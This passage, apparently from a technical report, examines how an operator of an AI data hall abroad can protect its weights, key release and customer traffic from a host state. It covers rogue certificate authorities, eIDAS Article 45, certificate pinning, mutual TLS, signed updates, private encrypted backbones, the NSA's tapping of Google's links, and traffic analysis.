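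DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, where Stargate UAE is under construction, asked Mozilla to include its root certificates. The Abu Dhabi company worked for the Emirati government and was already issuing certificates that browsers accepted, under intermediate certificates from the CA QuoVadis. In January 2019 Reuters reported that DarkMatter had been involved in a hacking operation against activists, journalists and foreign governments, which the company denied. Mozilla refused the request in July and stopped trusting the intermediate certificates too.

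Nobody had shown that DarkMatter signed a false certificate for interception, and some participants in Mozilla's public debate objected to a decision based on press reports. Their concern about procedure was reasonable, since a CA in another country might lose its trusted status on similar evidence. But a CA that plans to misuse its position has good reason to follow the rules until it does so, and a browser maker that waited for proof would act only after people had been harmed.

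### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

False certificates from a trusted CA can go unnoticed for more than a year. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a financial agency owned by the Croatian state, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the case. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Their contents support that explanation. They also listed unregistered names such as test12.hr, and the one Cloudflare published named a fictional company, TEST D.D.

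Fina revoked five of the 12 certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months. On November 6, 2024, Fina revoked three in a few minutes, which suggests that someone there had noticed the problem, but it then issued six more.

Cloudflare didn't learn of the certificates until September 2025, even though Fina had submitted them to the public logs and Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. The service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also owned so many names, with so many renewals, that staff couldn't review them by hand. Staff misclassified two outside reports to its vulnerability program, and Cloudflare finally learned of the certificates from a third report, on a public mailing list.

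The certificates could have fooled only software that trusted Fina. Microsoft's trust store included Fina by default, while those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse and no false routes for the address in past BGP data, but it acknowledged that it would probably not see an attacker already on the path, as a host state's carrier would be.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most DNS clients, unlike browsers, would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. A CA acting on a state's secret order would have good reason not to log its certificates.

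### Which links a trusted CA exposes

Linux servers usually come with Mozilla's list of trusted CAs, so a typical machine in an AI hall would have rejected Fina's certificates, although a customer's Windows program that relied on Microsoft's list would have accepted them. An operator can also run a private CA for its own connections and remove the standard list from the software that makes those connections. The links that carry weights, administration and logs then no longer depend on any public CA. Updates from outside suppliers are more difficult because suppliers use public certificates, but the operator can download the updates in its home country, check them and forward them over its own link.

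Customers around the world keep the standard lists, and every connection they make to the hall's public name ends on the host state's wires. A host state with a trusted CA could therefore intercept customers in any country, whereas an imposed root exposes only people who install it. (A host state without such a CA may be able to trick an honest one, unless the operator has restricted who can obtain certificates for the name.)

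Issuing a false certificate would put the state's CA at risk. If anyone finds the certificate, software makers may remove the CA, and all its honest customers will have to replace their certificates. A state might take that risk to get the key to a valuable model, but probably not for routine surveillance. A browser can drop a CA in days, but a program with its own copy of the list of trusted CAs continues to trust it until someone updates the copy. Such copies often contain only the roots, without restrictions like the ones Google placed on the French and Indian CAs.

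### Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation

Kazakhstan needed users to accept its root certificate, and DarkMatter needed Mozilla to accept its own. A government with a large enough market can try to require acceptance by law. The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and related services, has defined qualified website certificates since 2014. These certificates identify a site's legal owner as well as its domain name. Only providers that a member state has approved and put on its trusted list may issue them, but for years browsers could ignore the lists.

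The European Union revised its eIDAS regulation in April 2024. Article 45 now requires browser providers to recognize qualified certificates and display the owner's identity. It also bars mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation. Under Article 45a, a browser provider may act against a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, and it must report its measures. If the national supervisory body investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, it asks the provider to end those measures.

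Mozilla and other companies objected in a statement in late 2023. They warned that browsers might have to accept certificate authorities they had rejected or removed, and that a mistake or deliberate act by one member state would affect people in all the others. They also feared that browsers would need permission to demand safeguards such as public logging.

European Signature Dialog's *ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023) answered the statement point by point. The group represents companies that sell these certificates, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its best argument is that browser makers set the rules for European issuers while some of them also issue certificates themselves, and that an issuer that browsers stop trusting has no independent body to appeal to. The group added that qualified issuers already follow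 the CA/Browser Forum's rules, undergo yearly audits and answer to a national supervisor, and that a browser maker's mistake also affects everyone in the EU.

The complaint about unaccountable browser makers is fair, but it doesn't address the technical objection. An ordinary TLS certificate that identifies a site also authenticates the key that secures the connection, so a browser that has to accept the certificate for identification has to accept the key too, unless a standard separates the two functions. The group insisted that the law would not force issuers into browsers' trust stores "unless a QTSP is listed on the EU Trusted List", but every QTSP (qualified trust service provider) is on that list, so the exception covers all of them.

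The final law contains a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, that leaves browsers free to protect web security, domain authentication and encryption as they think best. Opponents replied that a recital can't override an article. The outcome therefore depended on the technical standards, where the browser makers largely got what they wanted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) names the standards, which apply from January 6, 2027.

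The browser standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires a browser to first set up the connection under its own security rules, which include its own list of trusted roots (ETSI, 2025). If the site's certificate fails, the procedure ends. Otherwise, the browser then checks the EU list to decide whether to show the owner's identity and the EU mark.

A site can meet the standard with one certificate or two. With one, the qualified certificate also secures the connection, so its issuer has to satisfy the browser maker as well as the EU, as Feisty Duck's *QWAC technical details emerge* explains. With two, the site secures the connection with an ordinary certificate, then uses the key of its qualified certificate to sign a published list of its ordinary certificates. The browser fetches the list, checks the signature and confirms that the connection's certificate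 is on it. The qualified certificate has a label limiting it to this purpose, so it can't secure a connection by itself.

Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, sought a weaker standard in October 2025, asking the Commission not to require qualified issuers to join the browser makers' root programs. The regulation that followed in December kept the browsers' own check. Browser makers have begun to comply. Firefox turned on support for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) by default for desktop users in version 153 (Mozilla, *enable QWACs by default on desktop*), released on July 21, 2026 (MDN, *Firefox 153 release notes for developers (Stable)*, 2026). The developers of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, added the roots on the EU list for the same reason (Chromium, *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome*).

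As it stands, Article 45 does not give an EU host state a new way to intercept traffic. An issuer under the state's influence could certify a false owner for a site, which might make an impostor more convincing, but the impostor would still need a certificate that the browser accepts under its own rules. For example, Fina is an EU provider, but Firefox would still reject its certificates at the first check because Mozilla's trust store doesn't include it.

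Of the five links, the law affects only customer traffic, and only from customers who use a browser. The Commission's regulation also lists standards for qualified certificates outside browsers, including those that banks use between their systems. But Article 45 requires only browser providers to recognize qualified certificates, so it doesn't force an operator's servers or a customer's own program to accept them.

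The protection for browser users depends on one step in ETSI's procedure. The articles that worried the critics are still in force, and the Commission can replace the standard with another. An operator would have warning of such a change, because the Commission would have to adopt and publish a new regulation. Few host states could copy the original idea, because browser makers could lose a market of about 450 million people by refusing to comply in the EU, but could block Kazakhstan's roots with little loss.

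## Certificate pinning

The forged certificates described so far all work because an ordinary TLS client accepts a key it has never seen before if any CA on its list has signed a certificate for it. With certificate pinning, the operator specifies in advance which key or CA the client should accept, and the client rejects all other certificates, even those signed by other CAs on its list.

An operator can pin certificates on any connection where it configures both ends, which covers the links for model weights, administration, key release and logs. It can also pin the connection for software updates if it forwards them from its own server in its home country.

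### What to pin

A client can pin the server's own key, the key of the public CA that issues the server's certificates, or the root of a private CA that the operator runs.

| What the hall's machines accept | Forged certificates that still pass | What forces a change on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own key | None, unless the attacker copies the private key | The server gets a new key |
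| A public CA's key | Any that the same CA signs, even by mistake | The CA moves to new keys |
| The operator's private root and no public ones | None, unless the attacker breaks into the private CA | The operator replaces its root |

Pinning a public CA doesn't protect against an attacker who can get a certificate from that CA. The jabber.ru and Virtualizor attackers both got their certificates from Let's Encrypt, so a client pinned to Let's Encrypt would have accepted them. Pin lists also tend to grow. In the September 2025 version of Chromium's pin list, Chrome accepts any of 20 keys for Facebook, most of which belong to commercial CAs and two of which are Let's Encrypt's roots. An attacker who controlled Facebook's domain for long enough to get a Let's Encrypt certificate would pass Chrome's pin check.

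With a private root, the operator can give its servers new keys and certificates without touching the machines abroad, and it can keep the root's private key offline in its home country. This works only if the private root replaces the public ones on those machines.

### A pinned connection, step by step

Suppose the operator pins the key of keys.developer.example. Before the machines leave for H, its engineers run the server's public key through SHA-256, a hash function, to get a 32-byte fingerprint. Finding a different key with the same fingerprint would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. They use the key and not the whole certificate because a renewed certificate can keep the same key. They write the fingerprint into the configuration of the hall's key-release software. When a machine in the hall restarts, the connection goes like this:

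1. The connection opens as in ordinary TLS, and the machine checks the name, dates, chain and signature.
2. The machine computes the fingerprint of each public key in the chain it has just verified and looks for one on its list.
3. If it finds a match, it asks for the decryption key. Otherwise it closes the connection before sending anything confidential.

If an impostor presents a certificate for its own key, the fingerprint won't match. If it copies the developer's real certificate, which is public, it can't produce the signature. Sending both certificates also fails, provided the machine checks fingerprints only against the chain it verified, not against everything the server sent.

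The source of the false certificate makes no difference. A registry can change where a domain name points, a hijacker can pass a CA's domain check, and a state can sign with its own root, but each gets a certificate for its own key. None of them has the developer's private key, which stays on a server outside H.

Pinning works only if the fingerprint in the hall's configuration is the right one. If the operator sends it over H's network without protection, the state can substitute its own, and the hall will accept the state's server and reject the real one. The operator therefore has to deliver the first pin by a route that the state doesn't control.

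### Mutual TLS

A pin on the hall's side protects the hall from a false key server, but the key server must also verify the hall's identity. In mutual TLS, the server requests a certificate from the client, in this case the hall. The client sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far with its private key. The server checks the certificate and the signature before releasing anything.

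Operators need both checks because either one alone leaves a gap. If the hall checks the server but identifies itself with a password, an impostor can't collect the password on the network, but anyone who steals it another way can use it from anywhere. If the server checks the hall but the hall doesn't pin the server, an interceptor can't get the decryption key, because the hall's signature is valid only for the session with the interceptor. But the interceptor can still pose as the developer and send the hall false commands or an altered model.

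The key server has to be as selective about client certificates as the hall is about server certificates. Until recently, many public certificates were valid for identifying clients as well as servers. If a key server had accepted any public certificate with the hall's name, the host state could have obtained one by passing a CA's web test for that name and used it to impersonate the hall, so mutual TLS would have added almost no protection.

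Public CAs are phasing out certificates for client authentication, which are used in mutual TLS. According to Com Laude's *Important SSL Certificate Changes Coming to Chrome in 2026*, Chrome's rules have required new public certificates to cover only server authentication since June 15, 2026. Certificates issued earlier remain valid until they expire. The rule doesn't apply to private CAs, so an operator that wants mutual TLS has one more reason to run its own.

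### What built-in pins have caught

In 2012 Chrome's built-in pins, which had exposed the DigiNotar attack, also helped reveal a CA certificate that the Turkish company TURKTRUST had issued by mistake (Entrust, *HTTP Public Key Pinning*, 2017). In March 2015 Google discovered unauthorized certificates for several of its domains. They came from an intermediate CA that CNNIC, the Chinese body that runs the .cn registry, had issued and that the company MCS Holdings apparently held. Langley wrote in *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2015) that almost all browsers and operating systems would have trusted these certificates, but that desktop Chrome and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected them because of the pins.

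The pins probably worked again during the registry hijacks of September 2026. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* lists google.com.gh and google.as among the names the attackers got Let's Encrypt certificates for. A year earlier, Chromium's pin list tied both names to keys that Google controls. Unless Google had since changed those entries, an up-to-date copy of Chrome should have rejected the certificates even before Google blocked them. The other brands the attackers hit were not protected this way, because the list had key sets only for Google and Facebook, apart from a test entry.

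Firefox is less strict about the same names. The version of its pin list that Mozilla published in April 2026 accepts 27 roots for Google's domains, not only Google's own. They include the old Comodo and USERTrust roots, which belong to the CA Sectigo, but not Let's Encrypt's. ZeroSSL, which issued one of the September certificates, has issued certificates under Sectigo's roots. Firefox might therefore have accepted a ZeroSSL certificate for a Google name on its list.

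### Why browsers dropped pins set by websites

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) extended pinning to any website. The site sent fingerprints of its keys in a header and specified how long the browser should remember them. During that time, the browser refused any certificate chain that contained none of those keys.

In October 2017 the Chrome team proposed to remove support for HTTP public key pinning. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) explained that sites had difficulty knowing which keys to pin. Different browsers and operating systems trust different roots, and certificate authorities rearrange their hierarchies independently of the sites they serve, so the same certificate could match a pin on one computer and fail on another. A mistake could make the site unusable. Palmer also cited a 2016 scan that found the pinning header on only 375 of the million most popular sites.

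Hostile pinning was also a danger. An attacker with a forged certificate, even for a few minutes, could have sent visitors' browsers a header pinning the attacker's key, and those browsers would have refused the real site after the attack ended. Chuat and Krähenbühl (2021), in *F-PKI*, call one version of this "ransom PKP", in which the attacker sells the site owner the private key that matches the pin. Palmer knew of no case of it. Chuat and Krähenbühl add that HPKP protected a visitor only after a first genuine connection, so a new customer in a host state that was already intercepting traffic would have had no protection.

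Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency as the replacement, and several participants in the discussion objected. One pointed out that a pin stops an attack immediately, whereas a log entry helps only after somebody notices it and contacts the CA, and the revocation reaches browsers. Another doubted that anyone would watch the logs for small sites. These are good objections, but neither concerns the risk of sites locking out their own visitors. Chrome removed HPKP in January 2019, and Firefox disabled it that November. Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, wrote that few sites had adopted it, largely because it was "too dangerous to use".

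Of these reasons, only the danger of a lockout applies to an operator's own machines. The operator knows exactly which software the machines run and which roots they hold. Hostile pinning can't happen because the machines get their pins from a configuration file, never from a server.

Chrome's built-in pins outlasted HPKP. Palmer had planned to remove them too once Chrome required public logging for all publicly trusted certificates, but Google instead extended them to Android in 2022. Stark (2022) noted in *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation* that pinning is off by default in other Chromium-based products, so a customer's browser may look and behave like Chrome but lack the pins.

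### Installed roots and customers' software

Chrome skips the pin check if a certificate chain ends at a root installed on the computer, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*. The justification is that anyone who can add a root can also make other changes to the computer, including to Chrome. That is true of an employer who manages its staff's laptops, but it was much less true in Kazakhstan, where the state had no other control over residents' computers. Because residents had installed the state's root themselves, Chrome's pins for Google's sites didn't protect them.

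Firefox makes the same exception by default, but according to a bug report to Mozilla, its settings include a strict mode that always enforces pins. An operator could turn this on for its staff, though it would protect only the sites on Firefox's own list.

Browser makers have a practical reason for the exception, since strict pins would cut off users behind intercepting proxies from every pinned site. O'Neill, Ruoti and colleagues (2014), in *TLS Proxies*, used online advertisements to run a small program in visitors' browsers that recorded the certificates the browsers received. About one connection in 250 went through an intercepting proxy. In the first of their two studies, with 2.9 million tests, 71 percent of the false certificates named firewall software as their issuer and 13 percent named a corporate network.

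An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it builds pins into the software it gives its customers. The software would stop working at companies that inspect their employees' traffic. Makers of inspection products deal with this by exempting pinned applications, as dope.security's *Certificate pinning and SSL inspection* explains, but each customer would have to agree to the exemption. Customers who write their own programs can pin the service's key themselves, but most won't bother, and those who do depend on the developer to warn them before the key changes.

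*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* recommends offering a Tor hidden service, whose address is its public key, so the address serves as the pin and no CA is involved. This might suit a few customers with unusual fears, but they would still need a trustworthy source for the address.

### Lost keys and shorter certificates

If the operator pins one key and then loses it, every machine in the hall will reject the replacement server. Staff can't fix the configuration remotely if the administration link uses the same pin, so somebody may have to travel to H. The usual precaution is to generate a second key pair as a backup, store its private key offline and pin both keys from the start. If the operator loses the first key, it puts the second into service and sends the machines a new list with a fresh backup. Google's and Facebook's pin entries in Chrome both include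 a backup.

Google (2023) called pinning brittle and "rarely worth the risks" for most sites, but still useful for sensitive connections where one organization runs both the client and the server. Its examples were browsers, automatic updates and package managers, and an AI hall and its key server fit the description equally well. Google also recommended that clients stop enforcing pins that haven't been updated recently, as Chrome does after ten weeks.

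The advice to let pins expire when software stops receiving updates is wrong for an AI hall. Expiry guards against accidents, but a host state can block updates on purpose. If the hall's software dropped its pins after ten weeks without an update, the state could block updates for ten weeks and then present a forged certificate. The hall's pins should never expire on their own, which makes the backup key more important.

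Shorter certificate lifetimes make pins on public certificates harder to maintain. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. At 47 days, a server will need about eight certificates a year. If its renewal software generates a new key each time, as many programs do, an operator that pins the server's key will have to update its machines just as often and risk a lockout each time. Pinning the CA also requires maintenance. Notes in Mozilla's pin list describe DigiCert moving its customers from one root to a second, with a third to follow, and Mozilla lists all three.

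Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* describes a similar failure. Developers of other applications had copied Chrome's list of approved logs into their software, and several suffered "severe breakage" when Google changed the list. An operator that depends on a public CA's keys faces the same risk, because the CA can change them for its own reasons.

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit some of the damage that pins are meant to prevent. Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last about six days. Unmitigated Risk argues that if the rules had required lifetimes that short for everyone, the exposure from the certificates Fina issued for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 would have lasted days instead of months. But an attacker who still controls the network path can renew the certificate, as the one at jabber.ru did.

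After the registry hijacks of 2026, Google advised domain owners to monitor the certificate logs for all their domains and to publish restrictive CAA records. But monitoring detects a fraudulent certificate only after it has been issued, and attackers who control a domain's DNS records can get around its CAA policy. For an operator's own links, a private root is better. The limits on public certificate lifetimes don't apply to a private CA, and the operator decides when its keys change.

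### Signed updates

An operator can't easily pin its software suppliers' servers, because the suppliers change the servers' keys without telling it, but it can check the software itself. The supplier signs each update with a private key, and the program that installs updates already contains the matching public key. Before installing a package, the program computes the package's hash and uses the public key to verify the supplier's signature on that hash. The public key is a pin for the file rather than the connection, so the check works whichever server delivered the file and whatever certificate that server had.

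Chrome's most privileged process accepts data only if Chrome can prove that it came from Google, either by checking a signature against a key that ships with the browser or by fetching the data from a pinned server. Firefox keeps its pins for Mozilla's update servers in test mode, where it reports mismatches but still allows the connection. Mozilla's file doesn't give the reason, but enforcing a faulty pin there could block the update needed to correct it.

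Signatures would have stopped the malicious package in the August 2026 hijack of Virtualizor's updates, because the attacker had no access to the company's machines and couldn't have used a signing key stored there. Signatures would not have protected customers who logged in to the billing site during the hijack, and the company told them to change their passwords.

A valid signature doesn't show that an update is current. An interceptor can deliver an old, properly signed package with a known flaw, or keep reporting that no update exists. The installer should therefore refuse older versions and require a signed statement, valid for only a few days, that identifies the latest version. If the operator forwards updates from home, it can also sign the ones it has approved with its own key. The hall's machines then need to trust only that key, and a supplier's mistakes do less harm.

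### What the state sees

When an interceptor presents a false certificate to a pinned machine in the data hall, the machine returns an error and closes the connection, without showing a warning that an engineer could click past. The interceptor learns only the name the machine requested and perhaps which TLS software it uses.

If the machine records the certificate chain it rejects, the operator has evidence of an attack and not just of a bad connection. A chain that leads to a public CA also proves that this CA signed a false certificate. The state can't tell from outside whether a connection is pinned, so every attempt risks exposing the CA. The state can avoid that risk by using its own root, but the hall will reject those certificates too.

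The operator loses this advantage if its software retries without the pin after several failures, because the state then only has to make the pinned attempts fail. Without such a fallback, the state can only let the connection through unread or block it, and a block at the wrong moment leaves a restarted data hall unable to unlock its weights.

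## Private backbones

Pins control which keys a machine trusts, but a pinned connection's packets still cross the public internet, where distant networks can announce false routes. Large technology companies keep much of their traffic off the public internet by connecting their data centers with links that only they use, which form a private backbone. An AI developer could connect its hall in H to its home network the same way. Sellers call several quite different arrangements "private," so an operator worried about the host state should ask whose equipment carries the traffic inside H in each case.

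### Kinds of private link

| Arrangement | What the operator gets | Who handles the traffic inside H | Do public BGP and DNS matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned fiber | The cable and the equipment at both ends | The operator, perhaps with a local contractor for repairs | No |
| Leased dark fiber | Unused glass in a carrier's cable, which the operator lights with its own equipment | The operator's equipment, over a cable the carrier owns and can open | No |
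| Leased wavelength | One color of light in a fiber that the carrier shares among customers | The carrier's optical equipment | No |
| Carrier's private circuit | A service that delivers data between agreed sites | The carrier's switches and routers | No, but the carrier's internal routes decide where the data goes |
| Encrypted tunnel over the public internet | Two gateways that encrypt everything they send each other | Every network on the way | BGP does; DNS does if one gateway finds the other by name |

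A foreign company can rarely lay its own cable across another country, so for most halls the available options start at the second row. Even with dark fiber, the carrier keeps physical access, because long routes need amplifiers about every 80 kilometers, and these are usually in the carrier's huts.

The private circuit deserves the most suspicion, because it is private only in the sense that the carrier keeps its other customers out. If the carrier's routers forward the operator's packets, the state can order the carrier to connect another site to the circuit or to send packets for 10.20.1.7 to a machine in H, much as Turk Telekom redirected traffic with internal routes in 2014. On a dark fiber or a wavelength, the carrier doesn't forward packets by address, so it would have to pass the whole signal through its own machine to redirect them.

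### What a private link closes

The operator can lease a wavelength from the hall to its home network and give the key server an address that the operator never announces on the internet. The hall's packets will then still take the private link, whatever routes a hijacker in a third country announces.

This protection can fail if the hall's routers learn routes both over the backbone and from a carrier in H. Suppose the home network still announces 10.20.0.0/22 publicly, and the carrier passes on a forged route for 10.20.1.0/24. The routers prefer the forged route because it is more specific than the backbone's /22, so they send the key request to the hijacker. The operator can prevent this with a filter that rejects routes for its own prefixes from any other network, or by keeping the private network on routers with no internet connection.

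A hall on a private backbone also doesn't need public DNS, since it can use a resolver at home or a fixed address. It doesn't need public certificates either. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* describes a system called ALTS, in which services inside Google's network prove their identities to each other with certificates from an internal CA.

A tunnel over the public internet gives only part of a private backbone's protection. A hijacker who captures a gateway's address can stop the tunnel, but receives only ciphertext and can't pose as the gateway without its key. The operator has to avoid identifying the gateways by public certificates, though, because a hijacker with a forged certificate could then pose as a gateway.

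A backbone can also help protect customer traffic, which pins mostly couldn't. Google answers its customers at front ends around the world and carries their requests over its own network to wherever the service runs. If an AI operator did the same and kept its front ends outside H, the service's public name would resolve to addresses that H's carriers don't serve. A CA's checks on that name and connections from customers in other countries would then end outside H. The state would have to use the harder methods, such as a hijack abroad or an order to a CA. Requests from customers inside H would still cross its carriers, and a government that hosts a data center in order to have AI at home may refuse to let its citizens' requests leave the country and come back.

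### The tapping of Google's links

Before 2013 some of the largest companies treated traffic on their private links as confidential. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's (reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, 2013). Each company had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for its own use. Guards and biometric checks protected the Google data centers at either end of these links.

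Google ended its users' encrypted connections where the public internet met its own network, then moved their data around inside that network unencrypted. An NSA slide showed this meeting point, with a handwritten note that encryption was "added and removed here!" and a smiley face.

According to the story, GCHQ fed the copied stream into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the two companies' internal data formats, which had evidently given them no protection, and filters discarded material such as Google's web crawler output. The program, MUSCULAR, sent 181,280,466 records to NSA headquarters in 30 days. The account includes no false routes or forged certificates.

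The Post didn't learn where the taps were. *Annex 7*, a summary of the Snowden allegations, states that the records came from a British collection point, so Britain was probably in the position H would be in with an AI hall. In *NSA may have tapped data on cables*, Perlroth and Markoff reported in November 2013 that people who knew the companies' networks suspected the carriers' cables, particularly those of Level 3, whose fiber both companies used, but that nobody could say for certain.

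Level 3 replied that it complied with the laws of every country where it operated and gave governments access to customer data only when local law compelled it. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link That Gave The Feds A Way* (2013) took this as a strong hint that the carrier had helped and was under a gag order. The reply is thin evidence of that, because a carrier that had never helped anyone could have said the same. But it accurately describes a licensed carrier's position, and an operator should expect the same policy from any carrier in H.

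The customer may never find out, either. Perlroth and Markoff also reported that when Ladar Levison, who ran Snowden's email service, was slow to install a tap the FBI wanted on Snowden's account, the bureau installed one without him. Levison couldn't tell whether the tap was in Level 3's network or in the building that housed the servers, and the building's manager said he couldn't discuss it.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, disputed the Post's story and said the agency was "not authorized" to do this without going through a court, according to PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*. The Post had already explained that the surveillance court has no jurisdiction outside the United States, so his statement didn't settle the matter. Google evidently believed the report. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged that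 the government had apparently intercepted data from "our private fiber networks", according to the later edition of the story in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post*.

Google was already hurrying to encrypt the links. Eric Grosse, its head of security engineering, had announced the work in September 2013, before the Post approached the company. In March 2014 Google's *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* announced that the company now encrypted every Gmail message in transit between data centers. Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story came out, but within a month it said it was encrypting its links too.

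### Encrypting the link

Operators mostly use two standards to encrypt these links. One is MACsec, which works on Ethernet frames, the units in which neighboring network devices exchange data. The sending device encrypts the contents of each frame and adds a sequence number and a check value. The receiving device rejects any frame that somebody has altered or replayed and decrypts the rest, so the device at the end of each MACsec hop has the plain text. On a dark fiber or a wavelength, the two ends can be the operator's own routers, one in the hall and one at home. On a private circuit, the hop may end at the carrier's first switch in H, in which case MACsec protects the data from someone tapping the cable under the street but not from the state.

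With IPsec, a gateway in the hall encrypts each whole packet, including its internal addresses, and puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the gateway at home. The carriers see only the two gateways, however many routers the packet crosses. The obvious design is therefore IPsec between the operator's gateways in the hall and at home, with MACsec underneath where the link allows it.

AWS says in *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* that it encrypts all traffic leaving its secured facilities and encrypts traffic between its regions twice, once in the virtual network and once on the physical link. Google encrypts traffic within and between its data centers and has added a key exchange meant to resist quantum computers, which would help if a state stored ciphertext now in the hope of reading it later. Encryption in software took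 only about 0.7 percent of Google's processing power, according to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, and the company has since moved much of the work to network cards.

These promises cover the companies' own links but not a customer's private circuit. Microsoft encrypts traffic between its data centers with MACsec, but its *Define network encryption requirements* warns that ExpressRoute, its private connection service, doesn't encrypt traffic over a customer's private connection. Customers with the version that supports MACsec have to turn it on and supply their own key. On Google's equivalent, MACsec covers only the link between the customer's router and Google's edge, so Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* recommends adding IPsec or TLS. AWS advises customers to check that their carrier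 encrypts traffic across the carrier's own network.

An operator also has to decide what happens when encryption fails. One of AWS's newer services passes customer traffic only while the encryption session is active. A link that falls back to plain text has the same weakness as software that retries without its pin, because H's carrier would only have to disrupt the key negotiation. A backup path with weaker checks than the main one is vulnerable in the same way. If the carrier supplies the encryption with the circuit and holds the keys, H can order it to hand them over. The operator therefore needs its own keys and has to get them into the hall by a route H doesn't control.

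### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides what crosses a link but not how much, or when. Suppose the developer sends a one-terabyte model to the hall over a link of 100 gigabits per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds.

Anyone watching the link sees it jump to full capacity for about 80 seconds, plus a few more for packet headers. The state therefore learns the delivery date and the model's approximate size. At one byte per parameter, a terabyte is about a trillion parameters.

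On an otherwise quiet link, the state may learn to recognize the short key request that a restarted machine sends, and block the link at that moment. Customer traffic has patterns too, because many AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so packet sizes follow the length of the words. *MAC Privacy protection*, a proposal from IEEE 802.1, the group that maintains MACsec, warned that frame sizes and timing can in some cases reveal detailed content.

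The operator can hide these patterns by sending at a constant rate. Hopps's *RFC 9347* (2023) specifies a way to do this with IPsec. The gateways continuously exchange packets of one fixed size at a fixed rate. They fill these packets with real data, splitting large packets and combining small ones, and send padding when there is no data to send. IPsec already allowed padding, but each padded packet could carry only one real packet, which wasted much of the bandwidth. strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)* documents the new mode in its free VPN software. MACsec got a similar extension the same year, and IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk* notes that the sender has to trade privacy against efficiency and delay.

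The cost of padding depends on the kind of link. The price of a leased wavelength normally doesn't depend on use, so filling it with padding costs little beyond the equipment. Over the public internet, a constant 100 gigabits per second adds up to more than a petabyte a day of traffic that someone must pay for. A cheaper way to hide a model delivery is to spread it out. Sending a terabyte over 24 hours takes only 93 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

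### Licensing, cutting and slowing

A state can prohibit a private link even if it can't read the traffic on it. In January 2017 China's industry ministry barred companies from setting up or leasing private lines, including VPNs, for cross-border business without its approval. It also told carriers that customers could use leased international lines only for their own internal office work. An AI facility serving foreign customers over its own backbone would have trouble complying with such a rule.

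The state can also attach conditions. Kazakhstan tried to require residents to accept interception in order to reach foreign sites. For a private link, the equivalent would be a license that requires the operator to decrypt its traffic at a gateway in H or to use encryption devices run by a local carrier. Unlike with a secret tap, the operator would know what it was agreeing to and could refuse, at the risk of losing the link.

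A host state can cut a link with one order to one carrier. The outage is conspicuous, but its cause can be hard to prove. *SCION Five Years Later* (Barrera, Reischuk and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan that severed several undersea cables and caused outages across Asia for days. A state could blame a ship's anchor or a faulty amplifier, and the operator would struggle to disprove this for at least a few hours.

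Slowing traffic is even harder to attribute. Russia slowed Twitter in 2021 with equipment that looked for the site's name in the opening message of each connection. If H cut the hall's link to one percent of its capacity, the terabyte would take 2 hours and 13 minutes to transfer instead of 80 seconds, and customers would notice long before the transfer finished. Key release would hardly be affected. Sending all the hall's traffic through a single encrypted tunnel has an advantage over separate connections, because the carrier can't easily pick out the logs and drop only those. To stop the alarms, it would have to stop everything, unless packet sizes and timing revealed which packets carried them.

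### Satellites and second landing countries

A satellite terminal on the hall's roof can avoid H's carriers if the signal returns to the ground in another country. It can't replace fiber, because at 200 megabits per second the one-terabyte model would take about 11 hours to transfer, and customer traffic would soon fill the link. But it could easily carry key release, administration and alarms, the traffic that a state most wants to cut at the right moment.

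But the hall needs the state's permission for the terminal, and governments have been tightening their control. India's licenses require satellite operators to bring local users' traffic down at gateways on Indian soil, so a satellite link there ends at another point under the state's control. In October 2026, India also moved to restrict services that it can't monitor (SatNews, *India Reinforces Security and Spectrum Safeguards, Restricting Unmonitored Starlink and NTN Entry*, 2026). Equatorial Guinea put Starlink's commercial operations under its telecom regulator in September (Telecompaper, *Equatorial Guinea places Starlink sales under regulatory supervision*). South Africa's regulator said in June that it couldn't issue new network licenses for the time being (McLeod, *Icasa's blunt message to Starlink and other satellite operators*, 2026).

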